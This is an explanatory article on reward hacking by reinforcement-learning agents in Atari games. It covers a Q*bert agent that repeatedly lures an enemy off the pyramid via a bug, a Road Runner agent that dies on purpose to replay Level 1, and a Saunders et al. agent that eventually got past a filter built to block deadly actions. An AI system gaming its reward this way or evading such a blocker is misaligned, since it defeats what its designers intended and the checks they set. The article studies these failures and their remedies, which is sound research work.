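# Atari agents that sacrifice lives or repeat parts of a game to collect points

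## Points, lives and how an agent is trained on an Atari game

For more than a decade, machine learning researchers have used old Atari video games to test programs called agents. An agent plays a game repeatedly and learns to do more of whatever raised its reward, which by convention is the game's own score. This usually produces competent play, but occasionally an agent scores well without progressing through the game. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes one such agent in Road Runner, a game in which a bird flees a coyote along a desert road. The agent kills itself at a precise moment on the first level, because this lets it replay part of that level and collect more points there.

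The general term for this is reward hacking. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, define it as the discovery of "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". Sometimes the agent exploits a bug in the game. In other cases, such as dying to replay a level, its behaviour is valid under the scoring rules, but the rules reward something nobody intended. Their best-known example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, where an agent circled in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. It could keep scoring this way only because the targets reappeared. Explaining such a case requires knowing how points become available again, what the agent loses when it dies and when play stops.

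### From the screen to a reward

Nearly all research on Atari agents uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented it as a common test for learning programs. The ALE is built on Stella, an open-source program that imitates the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, on a modern computer.

At each step, the ALE sends the agent the current screen, a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The agent picks one of 18 joystick actions (nine positions of the stick, each with or without the fire button). Stella runs the game forward, and the ALE subtracts the old score from the new one to get the reward. If the agent shoots an enemy and the score goes from 1,200 to 1,300, the reward is 100. If the score doesn't change, the reward is 0, even if the move was a good one. The console produces 60 frames a second, and agents usually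 hold each action for several frames. Bellemare and colleagues let theirs act every five frames, or 12 times a second. Acting every four frames, or 15 times a second, is also common.

The agent gets no instructions, and nothing in its input identifies finishing a level as the goal. Reaching the next level affects what it learns only if the game awards points for it or the next level has points to collect. One odd consequence appeared in the first benchmark results, where the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape was to do nothing, since a player who does nothing never loses a point.

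Precisely timed tricks are also easier to learn on the Atari 2600 than in most settings. The console has no source of randomness, so in almost every game the same actions from the same start produce the same result. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues tested how much an agent can gain from this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). They compared the Brute, an algorithm that mostly replays the best sequence of actions it has found so far, with the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. The Brute lost to DQN in three games out of five, but in Asterix it averaged 6,909 points against DQN's 3,501. The researchers then made the emulator repeat the previous action instead of taking the new one, with probability 0.25. The Brute's average in Asterix fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Machado and colleagues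 recommend these "sticky actions" as a standard setting, and a trick that still works under them must be more than a memorised sequence of button presses.

### Episodes, returns and discounting

An episode is one stretch of play over which researchers add up the reward. In the ALE it starts on the first frame after a reset and normally ends at game over. Since each reward is a change in the score, the rewards of a whole game add up to the final score, which researchers report.

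Most agents learn to maximise a slightly different sum, the discounted return, in which later rewards weigh less. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each decision it lies in the future:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present decision, r₁ the reward one decision later, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, and 15 decisions a second, the value of 100 points depends on when they arrive:

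- 10 decisions ahead (under a second): 100 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90
- 100 decisions ahead (about 7 seconds): 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37
- 500 decisions ahead (about 33 seconds): 100 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7

So in practice the agent looks only seconds ahead. Suppose a game pays a 5,000-point bonus for finishing a level, and the end of the level is 500 decisions away. The bonus is worth as much on the scoreboard as fifty 100-point enemies, but it adds only about 33 to the return, which is less than one such enemy within reach would add.

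Researchers accept this mismatch because, as Machado and colleagues note, agents generally reach higher scores when they maximise the discounted sum, even though they are evaluated on the plain one. They add that discounting discourages agents from putting off scoring. But the mismatch means an agent can learn a habit that is best for the discounted sum and poor for the score researchers judge it by.

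### What a lost life costs

In many Atari games the player has several lives, and the game ends when the last one is lost. The rules for losing and gaining lives vary by game. In Breakout, the player loses a life whenever the ball gets past the paddle. According to *Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a Seaquest player loses a life when their submarine hits a shark, a torpedo or another submarine, runs out of oxygen, or surfaces with no rescued diver on board. The player gains an extra life every 10,000 points.

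In the usual setup, an agent loses no points when it loses a life. Researchers can add a penalty. For example, the *Arcade Learning Environment* adapter in Tensorforce, a software library for training agents, has a setting for one, which defaults to 0.0. Without a penalty, death affects the agent's return only by changing the reward it can still collect. On the last life, the agent loses all the reward it would have collected by surviving. On an earlier life, the effect is the difference between what it would have collected by surviving and what it will collect from wherever the game puts it back, with one fewer life. That difference is usually a loss, but dying can raise the return if the game puts the player back at the start of a stretch full of easy points and the way ahead is dangerous or offers few points.

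Gaining an extra life likewise may not add any points at the time, but it lets the agent keep playing and score more later. Agents can still learn to earn extra lives. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes an agent playing Video Pinball, where balls take the place of lives. The agent steers the ball through one particular pipe exactly four times, which secures an extra ball, and only then switches to the other side of the table for more points. The game gives no further extra ball until the player has lost one, so a fifth pass would bring the agent no closer to another.

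*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an idealised agent avoids death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. The theorem concerns a death after which nothing follows, which in an Atari game is game over rather than the loss of one life. An agent with two lives in reserve can lose one and go on scoring, so the theorem does not imply that it will protect every life, even though most Atari rewards are positive.

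### Settings that change the sums

Researchers often alter the terms of play for training, and some of the alterations change what dying or repeating is worth.

Life-loss termination ends an episode each time the agent loses a life, although the game itself continues. The agent therefore learns as if it could collect no points with its next life. Mnih and colleagues trained the original DQN this way in 2015 but tested it on whole games. They wanted to teach the agent that dying is bad, which is hard to learn when the consequences arrive only at game over. Opinion has since turned against the practice. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only at game over, because the benefit of life-loss termination is doubtful and a general learner should not depend on game-specific information. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains the ALE, strongly encourages researchers to avoid the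 practice and to report it clearly if they do use it. The choice makes a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge.

Reward clipping limits every reward to the range from -1 to +1 before the agent learns from it. Some games award single points and others award thousands, and clipping lets researchers use the same settings for all of them. Scores move in whole points, so every gain becomes 1, and a 5,000-point bonus counts the same as a 100-point enemy. An agent trained on clipped rewards therefore learns to score often, which does not always produce the highest score. According to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*, the ALE's interface for running many games in parallel has clipping on and life-loss termination off by default.

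An episode cap stops play after a set number of frames, even if the game is not over. Bellemare and colleagues built one into the ALE because a few games might otherwise never end (an agent in Tennis can go forever without serving), and in their experiments they stopped every episode after 18,000 frames, or five minutes. The default has since risen to 108,000 frames, or roughly half an hour according to EnvPool, another package for running many games at once. If an agent can keep repeating something for points without dying, the cap determines its score. A ten-second loop worth 100 points yields 3,000 points in five minutes and 18,000 in half an hour, so the same behaviour can look mediocre in one set of results and impressive in another.

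### Score exploits

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) sorts the games of the ALE by how hard it is to find a high-scoring way to play. In the games it classes as easy, an agent can find one through ε-greedy exploration, which means taking the action it currently rates best or, with some small probability ε, a random one instead. The paper then separates out the easy games in which such an agent finds a score exploit, meaning that it "maximizes the score without achieving the game's stated objective". It lists eight: Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Road Runner, Seaquest, Up n Down and Tutankham. It describes the resulting behaviour as optimal from the ALE's perspective but uninteresting to humans.

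Q*bert is not on the list, although it later produced one of the most striking cases, an agent that jumps to its death so that an enemy follows. Its absence means little, because the paper considers score exploits only for the easy games and classifies Q*bert as hard. Q*bert is grouped with Bank Heist among the hard games that give rewards frequently but need more than occasional random moves to play well. Montezuma's Revenge is among the hard games that rarely give rewards. The paper describes its taxonomy as rough and does not explain the exploit in any of the eight games, so the list is useful for knowing where to look but is fairly thin evidence about any one game.

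A year later, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reprinted the list but defined the term differently, as games where agents reach superhuman scores "without necessarily playing the game as a human would". This definition is looser. It would include a game where an agent beats every human by finishing the levels in some peculiar way, which the 2016 definition would exclude because the agent still achieves the game's objective. The 2016 wording better describes agents that stop trying to get through a game.

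Many of these agents run a scoring loop, a sequence of actions that earns points and returns the game to a state from which they can repeat it. An agent that does this may not be maximising its score. The loop may be the best possible play under the scoring rules, or it may be a local optimum, where no small change in play improves the result but a quite different way of playing would score more. Machado and colleagues warn that some games let an agent maximise its score by "getting stuck", repeatedly collecting small rewards and neglecting what a person would take to be the main goal. "Maximise" suggests the first case and "stuck" suggests the second, and the two need different remedies. If the loop is the maximum, a better learning algorithm will only run it more reliably, and someone has to change the reward or the rules. If the agent is at a local optimum, better exploration may be enough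 to free it. Watching the agent repeat the loop isn't enough to tell which case applies, because that depends on what an agent that plays on could have scored in the same number of frames.

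## Q*bert: jumping to death so that an enemy follows

In 2018, three researchers at the University of Freiburg described a Q*bert agent that had learned to repeatedly jump off the pyramid so that an enemy would follow it and die. They wrote that each kill earned enough points to replace the lost life, but the game's manual contradicts this. A more likely explanation is a bug that lets the player make the jump without losing a life.

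### The rules of the Atari 2600 version

Q*bert is an arcade game that Parker Brothers adapted for the Atari 2600 in 1983. The player makes a round orange creature hop around a pyramid of cubes. On the first level, each cube changes to a target colour when the creature lands on it and stays that colour. Once every cube has the target colour, the round ends and a new pyramid appears. According to Arcade History, an online catalogue of games, the Atari version has six rows of cubes instead of the original seven, so its pyramid has 21 cubes.

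The main enemy is Coily, a snake. He arrives as a purple ball, rolls to the bottom of the pyramid, hatches, and chases the player from cube to cube. A player who hops off the edge loses a life and starts the next one on the top cube. According to Parker Brothers' *Q bert 1988 Atari 2600 instruction manual* (1983), the player can get rid of Coily only by using one of the flying discs beside the pyramid. The player waits on the cube next to a disc until Coily is close, then hops aboard. The disc carries the player to the top while Coily falls into space. The number of discs varies by round but is always limited, so a player who follows the manual can kill Coily only a few times on each pyramid.

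The manual lists these points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Changing a cube to the target colour | 25 |
| Catching the green ball (harmless) | 100 |
| Catching Sam (harmless, but changes cubes back) | 300 |
| Luring Coily off the pyramid | 500 |
| Completing a round | 3,100 |

One kill is worth 500 points, as much as 20 of the pyramid's 21 cubes. Completing a pyramid on the first level earns at least 21 × 25 + 3,100 = 3,625 points, as much as 7.25 kills.

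The player starts with four lives and gains one after the first five rounds, then one for every four rounds after that. The manual for Atari's own later release of the game gives the same rule. A player who never leaves the first pyramid should therefore never gain a life, whatever the score.

### Training by ranking whole games

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, wanted to know whether a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could match a more specialised one that OpenAI had published the year before. An evolution strategy doesn't estimate the value of individual actions, as DQN does. It makes random changes to a whole network, lets the changed copies play, and moves the network towards the copies that scored best. The Freiburg version, which the paper calls canonical, works like this:

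1. Start with a neural network whose roughly 1.7 million parameters have random values. The network takes in the last four processed screens and outputs a number for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest number.
2. Make 798 copies, and add a different set of small random numbers to the parameters of each.
3. Let each copy play one episode and record its total score.
4. Sort the copies by score, keep the best 50 and discard the rest.
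5. Take a weighted average of the random changes in those 50 copies, and add it to the original network.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the new network.

In symbols, if θ is the list of parameters, σ the size of the changes and ε₁, ε₂, … the random changes in order of score, the update is

θ_new = θ + σ·(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

The weights w fall quickly with rank. Under the paper's formula, the best copy gets about 8.2 percent of the total weight, the tenth gets 3.4 percent and the fiftieth gets 0.02 percent. A copy that finds a high-scoring trick therefore strongly influences the next network, even if few other copies find it.

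OpenAI's method also makes randomly changed copies of a network and compares their scores, but it tests each change together with its exact opposite. It then uses the ranks of all the copies to estimate which direction of change improves the score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote their own version because OpenAI had not released its Atari code.

They tried both methods on eight games, with three training runs per game and method. Each run used 400 processors for ten hours, which the paper labels "5 hours" because it equals five hours on 800 processors. They then tested each run's final network in 30 games, each beginning with up to 30 idle actions so that the games would not all start the same way.

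Several of the researchers' settings matter for what the agent learned in Q*bert. They did not clip rewards, so killing an enemy counted as 500 and changing a cube's color as 25. They capped episodes at 25,000 decisions, or about 28 minutes of play at four frames per decision. They also ran each episode through all the lives so that the agent could learn strategies that span several of them, which would have been impossible if episodes had ended when a life was lost.

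### What the agent learned

Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe the behaviour from videos of the trained agent. The agent gathers some points at the start of the game and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until the enemy is right next to it, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies too. The agent then returns to the pyramid and repeats this "over and over". A picture in the paper shows the agent at the upper left of the pyramid with a purple, spring-shaped enemy, which is Coily.

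The average Q*bert scores after the full training time were:

| Run | Canonical strategy | OpenAI's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,300 |

The canonical strategy's score of 263,242 almost certainly comes from a bug that makes the platforms blink and gives nearly a million points, rather than from baiting Coily. One network triggered the bug in 8 of its 30 evaluation games. Without the 263,242 run, the canonical strategy's advantage over OpenAI's is much smaller, and its worst run scored 5,137, about the same as OpenAI's middle run.

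The paper does not state which run produced the baiting. It may not be any of the three in the table, because the researchers also trained networks that averaged the best 10, 20, 100, 200 or 400 copies. The middle run is a natural candidate, but its score is ambiguous. All the game's rewards are multiples of 25, and the reported average and spread fit 28 evaluation games that ended on 16,675 and two that ended on 16,650. A score of 16,675 could come from 33 kills and 7 cubes, which would mean the agent baits Coily for most of the game. It could equally come from four completed pyramids, four kills and 7 cubes, which would mean the agent plays fairly normally.

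Those near-identical scores show that the play varied little between evaluation games. The paper reports no test with sticky actions, the random repeats of the agent's previous action that Machado and colleagues recommend, so it doesn't show how well the baiting would work if the timing were slightly off.

### Can a kill pay for a life?

According to the paper, the agent loses a life with each jump, but killing the enemy "yields enough points to gain an extra life again". If a game awards a life every E points and the agent collects P points between one death and the next, it loses one life per cycle and gains P/E lives on average. The loop can therefore continue forever only if P is at least as large as E.

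On the Atari 2600, points never earn an extra life, so the points from killing an enemy cannot replace the life lost in the jump. An agent that stays on the first pyramid and loses a life with every jump can jump four times. Even if the last kill counts, the jumps earn 2,000 points, compared with 3,625 for completing the pyramid once.

Perhaps the manual is wrong, or the researchers had another version's rules in mind. Home versions of the game for other machines do award lives by score. In one of them, according to Parker Brothers, the first extra life comes at 6,000 points and another comes every 12,000 points after that. But a kill there is also worth 500 points, so it takes 24 kills to earn one of the later lives. Each death would return 1/24 of a life, and four lives would last for

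4 × (1 + 1/24 + 1/24² + …) = 4 × 24/23 ≈ 4.2 jumps

on average. To keep the loop going, the agent would have to collect another 11,500 points between jumps, and an agent that has stopped working on the pyramid has no obvious way of doing so.

Converting the Atari 2600 rule into points gives much the same result. Completing four rounds earns a life and at least 4 × 3,625 = 14,500 points, the equivalent of 29 kills. So if the agent did repeat the jump many times, as the paper reports, the kills were not making up for the deaths, and the jump must have set the agent back little or not at all.

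### A jump that costs no life

The Atari Compendium, a reference site that catalogues bugs in Atari games, has an entry for the bug the Freiburg agent found. If the player jumps off the pyramid to the left from the cube just left of the top, with Coily close behind, Coily falls and the player doesn't lose a life. The site lists this as a variant of an older bug, in which the player jumps off to the right from the top cube. With the older bug, a player can run the score past 100,000, where the counter rolls over, without leaving the first pyramid.

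Players knew about the older bug by 2006, when a participant in a high-score contest on the AtariAge forum asked whether the "top-jumping bug" should be off-limits. The organiser agreed that it should (Ze_ro (2006), in *HSC Season 4 Week 3 Qbert*). Another player was sceptical, having tried the jump and lost a life. A third then made it work in an emulator by following instructions to jump when Coily is on a cube just below and ready to pounce. A fourth confirmed that each fall earned 500 points. The failed attempt suggests that the timing matters.

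After the Freiburg paper came out, players discussed it in mckafka99's thread *Qbert infinite points* (2018). A player called FujiSkunk described the jump from the top cube in more detail. If Coily lands on the cube just as the player leaves it, the player appears to die, but the death doesn't count. FujiSkunk reported that this worked every time. The same post describes a way to kill Coily without an apparent death. The player lures him to the top cube, then hops down to the bottom of the pyramid, crossing back and forth over the gap in the middle, and sometimes Coily jumps off by himself. This is less reliable, so it earns points more slowly.

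In a 2020 post in LS650's thread *AI beats Qbert in all new way* (2018), a player called ChildOfCv gives a plausible mechanism for why Coily follows the player over the edge. Partway through each hop, Coily chooses his next square by comparing his position with the player's. If the player is to the right, his target moves one square right, and otherwise it moves one square left. The same kind of comparison decides whether he goes up or down. The description includes no check that the target square is on the pyramid, so if the player has just gone over the edge, the rule can send Coily over it too, as also happens when the player boards a disc. ChildOfCv does not explain why the game fails to deduct a life.

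These accounts are by hobbyists, and only the Compendium's entry concerns the Freiburg agent's own jump. But they fit well with each other and with the two manuals, while the paper's explanation fits neither manual. Chrabaszcz and colleagues probably saw the agent die, saw that it had as many lives as before, and inferred that the 500 points had earned back the lost life. Anyone could easily check this by replaying the loop and seeing whether the number of remaining lives reported by the ALE falls.

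If the jump causes no net loss of lives, the agent can keep repeating it. After a fall, play resumes on the top cube, one hop from where the agent jumped, and another purple ball rolls down and hatches into another Coily. The agent can earn only 525 points from the cubes on the first pyramid, unless Sam changes some of them back, and the discs run out. New snakes keep appearing, however, so the agent can collect 500 points at a time until it reaches the episode cap.

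Software that implements life-loss termination ends the episode when the number of lives falls. If the number doesn't fall, the agent can go on collecting points from the loop. A penalty for each lost life would fail for the same reason.

### Why the training favoured baiting

The evolution strategy compares copies only by their total scores, so a copy that jumps off the pyramid ten times and ends on 5,200 points ranks above one that plays carefully and ends on 4,000. The ranking also ignores when the points came, so a kill 20 seconds away counts for its full 500 points. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and 15 decisions a second, the same kill would be worth 500 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 25 points, the same as one cube within immediate reach.

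Reward clipping would have reduced the attraction further, since a kill and a cube would each have counted as 1. The researchers link the lack of clipping to odd behaviour in other games. In Alien, their agent picks up an item that makes it invincible and then waits where enemies appear, collecting the points for each new one. They observe that large rewards drew their agents towards such behaviour, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective.

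Baiting is also easier to reach through small changes than finishing a pyramid. Suppose a network can recolour part of the first pyramid before it dies. A random change that lets it recolour two more cubes gains 50 points. A change that makes it jump off the pyramid when Coily is beside it gains 500, and can gain 500 again a little later. The 3,100-point bonus is larger, but the network gets none of it until it has recoloured all 21 cubes. Copies that bait Coily would tend to enter the best 50 well before any copy finishes the pyramid, and the averaging would then move the search towards them.

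That is how a search ends up at a local optimum. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that both methods often stayed at local optima for long periods. Their clearest example is Seaquest, where most runs produced an agent that dives to the bottom, shoots left and right, and soon dies for lack of oxygen. This strategy scores far more than random play, and almost any small change makes it worse, so the search has trouble finding a better one. They suggest keeping a varied population of networks and rewarding new kinds of behaviour, since runs with identical settings often ended with very different scores.

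They don't apply the label to the baiting in Q*bert, and whether it fits depends on speed. With no episode cap, an agent could score without limit by repeating a free jump that works every time, while later pyramids get faster and more dangerous. With a 28-minute cap, the score depends on how many points the agent earns per minute. Since a pyramid is worth as much as 7.25 kills, an agent that could reliably finish one in less time than seven kills take would do better to play on. As a rough guide to what is possible, the lowest of the 13 scores listed for the 2006 contest was 34,400, achieved without the bug and on the novice setting, which removes the red balls. To match that by baiting alone within the cap, the agent would need about 69 kills, or one every 24 seconds. The paper doesn't report how long a cycle took.

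A modified version of the game could help separate the two explanations. *JAXtari* (2026), an adaptation of the ALE designed to be easy to modify, includes a Q*bert without Coily and another in which only collectible items give rewards. Removing Coily would end the baiting but also make the pyramid much safer to finish, so the result would be hard to interpret. Leaving him in and setting the reward for killing him to zero would be more informative. If the same evolution strategy then learned to finish pyramids and scored more per minute than the baiting agent, the baiting was a local optimum. The experiment would first have to confirm that the modified game reproduces the free jump.

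## Road Runner: dying on the first level to play it again

In Road Runner, the agent that Saunders and colleagues describe dies on purpose to replay an easy stretch of Level 1 instead of entering Level 2. Each death uses up a life, unlike Coily's fall in Q\*bert, which seems to do the agent no harm. The Road Runner agent can therefore do this only a few times per game, and it benefits only while it plays Level 2 badly.

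### Seeds, trucks and the Coyote

Atari released Road Runner for the 2600 in 1989. The player controls the bird, which runs left with Wile E. Coyote behind it. The Farama Foundation's *RoadRunner* page, part of the ALE's documentation, gives the player three lives and lists these rewards:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Eating a pile of birdseed | 100 |
| Eating steel shot | 100 |
| Getting the Coyote hit by a mine, cannonball or rock | 200 |
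| Getting the Coyote hit by a truck | 1,000 |

The player loses a life when the Coyote catches the bird, picks it up in a rocket or shoots it with a cannon. Trucks, land mines, cliffs and falling rocks are also deadly. The list includes no bonus for finishing a level.

The list probably understates the value of seed. A player in a 2021 AtariAge contest, *Season 12 ~ Week 5 ~ Road Runner*, complained that "a missed pile of seed sets you back big time". Missing one would matter little if every pile were worth a flat 100 points, so piles eaten in an unbroken run are probably worth more. In most versions of the game the bird grows faint if it doesn't eat, but according to MobyGames' *Road Runner* entry, eating is optional on the 2600 and only earns points. Steel shot, which looks like slightly wider birdseed, also earns points, but it lets the Coyote use a magnet on the bird for a while.

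A player in an older contest thread, *High Score Club 9.22*, reported getting an extra life at 200,000 points. The agents in this section averaged about 50,000 at best, so they had only the original three lives.

TASVideos, a site for speedruns assembled frame by frame in an emulator, has the most detailed account of the levels. Level 1 is in effect a tutorial, where the Coyote never catches the bird if it keeps running left and the only hazard is an occasional truck. Level 2 adds land mines and gaps in the road, which the bird has to jump. The Coyote also gets closer than on Level 1, though Lobsterzelda (2019), in *Submission #6392*, notes that he still can't catch a bird that never stops. He has roller skates from Level 3, and Level 4 adds cannons and a rocket. According to AtariProtos' *Road Runner* page, most people will be lucky to see the fourth of the eight levels.

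After Level 8, the game starts again with a copy of Level 5 in place of Level 1. An agent can therefore replay Level 1, the easiest level, within a single game only by dying there.

None of these guides explains where play resumes after a death. Saunders and colleagues write that the agent repeats "part of Level 1", so the game must put the bird back somewhere earlier on the same road, where there must be points to collect. Lobsterzelda mentions that seed, trucks and mines appear at random, which suggests that the game generates them as the road scrolls by and keeps no record of the piles the bird has eaten. The Coyote also returns a few seconds after a truck flattens him.

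### A single description of the trick

Saunders and colleagues describe the precisely timed death in only a few sentences and attribute it to the long time an agent needs to master Level 2. They say deep learning agents are already known to use the trick, citing the 2016 list of score exploits, but that list gives only the game's name. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) wrote that agents on Road Runner typically reach superhuman scores through "a score exploit that differs greatly from human play", but they don't describe the exploit either.

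The papers broadly agree that agents exploit Road Runner's scoring, but only one reports that they do it by dying. Its account deserves some weight because the researchers trained agents on the game and watched videos of them. The other two papers could be describing a different trick, such as running circles around the Coyote to line him up with passing trucks, which earns 1,000 points each time. Players in *High Score Club 9.22* recommend this trick, and it doesn't require the Road Runner to die.

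Saunders and colleagues don't explain why the timing has to be precise. Plausibly, the agent does best to die late, after eating most of what there is to eat on Level 1. If it waits too long, it crosses into Level 2, and dying there would presumably restart it on that level.

The agent kills itself at the end of Level 1 to collect that level's points a second time. Popular lists of such cases often say it does this to avoid losing on Level 2, but the game takes away no points for a death on either level. Making Level 2 less dangerous would therefore help stop the behaviour only if it also let the agent score more there than by replaying Level 1.

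Human players also know that sacrificing a life can sometimes gain more points than it loses. The rules of *Season 20 Round 1* (2022), a contest on what appears to be the Nintendo version of Road Runner, forbid players to "intentionally die in order to replay a level". The rule covers a whole season of different games, so it isn't evidence that the trick works in this one. Saunders and colleagues claim only that a human gamer would never get stuck repeating the trick.

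### What a life is worth on each level

An example with invented numbers shows how an agent can get stuck. Suppose an agent collects 8,000 points on its way to the end of Level 1. If it dies there, it can replay the last part of the level for another 6,000. If it goes on to Level 2 instead, it collects 1,500 points per life before falling into a gap, and the next life starts on Level 2 again.

With three lives, the agent can die twice on Level 1 and use its last life on Level 2, for a total of

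8,000 + 2 × 6,000 + 1,500 = 21,500

Or it can go straight on and spend all three lives on Level 2:

8,000 + 3 × 1,500 = 12,500

Dying is clearly better. The table shows the same calculation for an agent that has improved somewhat on Level 2, and for one that has mastered it and gets well into the later levels with each life.

| Points per life from Level 2 onwards | Die twice on Level 1, then go on | Go on with all three lives |
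|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (clumsy) | 21,500 | 12,500 |
| 4,000 (improving) | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| 15,000 (mastered) | 35,000 | 53,000 |

Going on to Level 2 is the better choice only once a life earns more there than the 6,000 points it earns on Level 1. Below that, small changes in behaviour don't raise the agent's total. If the clumsy agent gives up one of its two deliberate deaths, its total falls from 21,500 to 17,000. Even an agent that has more than doubled its Level 2 score still does better by dying first. Saunders and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum because small changes don't improve on it, even though the best score in the table, 53,000, belongs to an agent that never dies on purpose.

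The habit also slows the agent's learning on Level 2, which would end the habit. In the example, the agent practises Level 2 with only one of its three lives. If it can't tell which life it is on, it may kill itself on the last one too and never reach Level 2. Discounting can add to the problem by reducing the value of points from later levels.

Level 2 is such an obstacle for the agent because it has to learn by trial and error to jump the gaps in the road, and it loses a life with each error. A person who sees a gap knows at once to jump it, and TASVideos describes the level as "still pretty simple". The easy first level helps a human beginner, but it gives the agent a reason to stay there. Dharna and colleagues make the general point that a game designed to teach and reward people doesn't necessarily give a learning agent a useful signal.

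### Higher scores were available

If the agents were stuck at a local optimum, someone playing differently should be able to beat them, and hobbyists do. The 2021 contest lists 34 players on the Atari 2600 version, with scores from 12,100 to 205,700 and a median of 71,250. Agents from the years around the Saunders paper did worse:

| Agent | Average score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9,264 | starts taken from human games |
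| Double DQN | 43,884 | starts taken from human games |
| A3C | 36,934 | sticky actions |
| A3C+ | 49,030 | sticky actions |

The first two scores are from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which introduced a version of DQN less prone to overestimating future rewards. The last two are from Bellemare and colleagues. A3C trains a network to output a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward, and A3C+ adds a bonus for visiting unfamiliar screens.

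These agents are superhuman by the usual standard, which is the score of the human tester in the Double DQN comparison. That tester scored only 6,878, and all 34 contest players beat that. The contest comparison isn't quite fair to the agents, because a contest player posts their best game of the week, while an agent's score is an average over many games. But one good game is enough to prove that a higher score is possible. One contestant reached 102,900 after getting past Level 4 for the first time, and still had two lives left when the joystick broke.

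So those agents weren't playing as well as the rules allow. It is less clear whether the best possible player would ever die on purpose. A player in the older thread wrote that "you can easily rack up 60K in points after the first level". If that means 60,000 points by the end of Level 1, playing the level three times would earn about 180,000, close to the best score in the 2021 contest, and replaying it could be a reasonable strategy even for an expert. If it means points from the later levels, the remark supports moving on to them.

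The table also doesn't show which agents died deliberately. Bellemare and colleagues tested A3C a second time without sticky actions and with life-loss termination, which leaves an agent no reason to sacrifice a life. A3C averaged 41,059, slightly more than before, so an agent evidently doesn't need the trick to score around 40,000. Newer agents score higher, but their totals alone don't show how they earned the points either. A log of the level on which each life ended would show whether they used the trick.

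### A penalty larger than any score

An equal penalty for every lost life could easily fail to stop this behavior. In the worked example, the agent loses all three lives whichever way it plays, so a penalty of 5,000 points per life would take 15,000 off both totals and leave their ranking unchanged. The penalty has to apply only to deaths on Level 1. The clumsy agent earns 6,000 points per life on Level 1 and 1,500 on Level 2, so a penalty above 4,500 points for each Level 1 death would make it go on to Level 2.

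Saunders and colleagues wanted to find out whether an agent can learn a task without ever committing certain forbidden acts, which they call catastrophes. In Road Runner, they counted any death on Level 1 as a catastrophe and penalized it heavily. They chose these deaths partly because the agent can easily avoid them at the last moment, usually by running away from the Coyote.

They used an A3C agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and didn't clip its rewards. Clipping would have ruined the experiment, since a clipped penalty can never be worse than -1 and a handful of seed piles would make up for it. The experiment had two phases:

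1. For the first four and a half hours a person watched the agent play a slowed-down game and stepped in whenever it was about to die on Level 1.
2. After that nobody stopped the agent, but each death on Level 1 brought a penalty.

The researchers set the penalty 15,000 above the best return that agents had achieved without supervision, so an agent could never gain overall by dying to replay the level. An agent that learned this would soon stop dying on Level 1.

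The penalised agent died far less often than one trained with no supervision, which died more than ten thousand times, or about once every 200 frames. But its death rate didn't appear to be falling towards zero. At unpredictable times during training, it also started playing in a way that killed it quickly, and it got very large negative scores before it recovered. Saunders and colleagues also trained a filter to block deadly actions, which reduced deaths much further, although an agent eventually got past an early version of it.

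The paper doesn't separate deliberate deaths from accidents, so many of the deaths that remained may have been mistakes rather than attempts to replay the level. Still, the agent kept dying after the incentive to die was gone, which is a problem for penalties as a remedy.

### Forgetting why not to die

Saunders and colleagues looked for the reason in Pong, a simpler game. They counted moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe, and again set a penalty larger than anything the agent could win. The agent still went there occasionally, even though it gained nothing by doing so.

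They considered two explanations. An A3C agent picks its actions at random according to the probabilities its network outputs, so it might sometimes pick a bad action by chance. Or the network might forget what it has learned. To tell these apart, they took an agent that had been through the training and measured how often it tried to enter the forbidden zone, with and without the random choice and with further learning on or off. These are the attempts per episode:

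| How the agent picks its action | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the network's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the network kept learning raised the rate of attempts. Turning off learning alone cut the rate by three quarters, and doing both brought it to zero. Continued learning therefore explains most of the attempts, with chance explaining a small part.

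Early on, the agent often gets the penalty and learns to avoid the zone. Its recent experience then no longer contains any penalties, but the network keeps adjusting to the rest of the game. Because the same connections serve every situation, these adjustments can gradually undo what the agent learned about the zone, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Eventually the agent tries the forbidden action again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it. Saunders and colleagues observed this drift in an agent that had mastered Pong, where the probability of a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

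A larger penalty doesn't fix this. The better the penalty works, the less often the agent experiences it, until the agent no longer gets any reminder of it.

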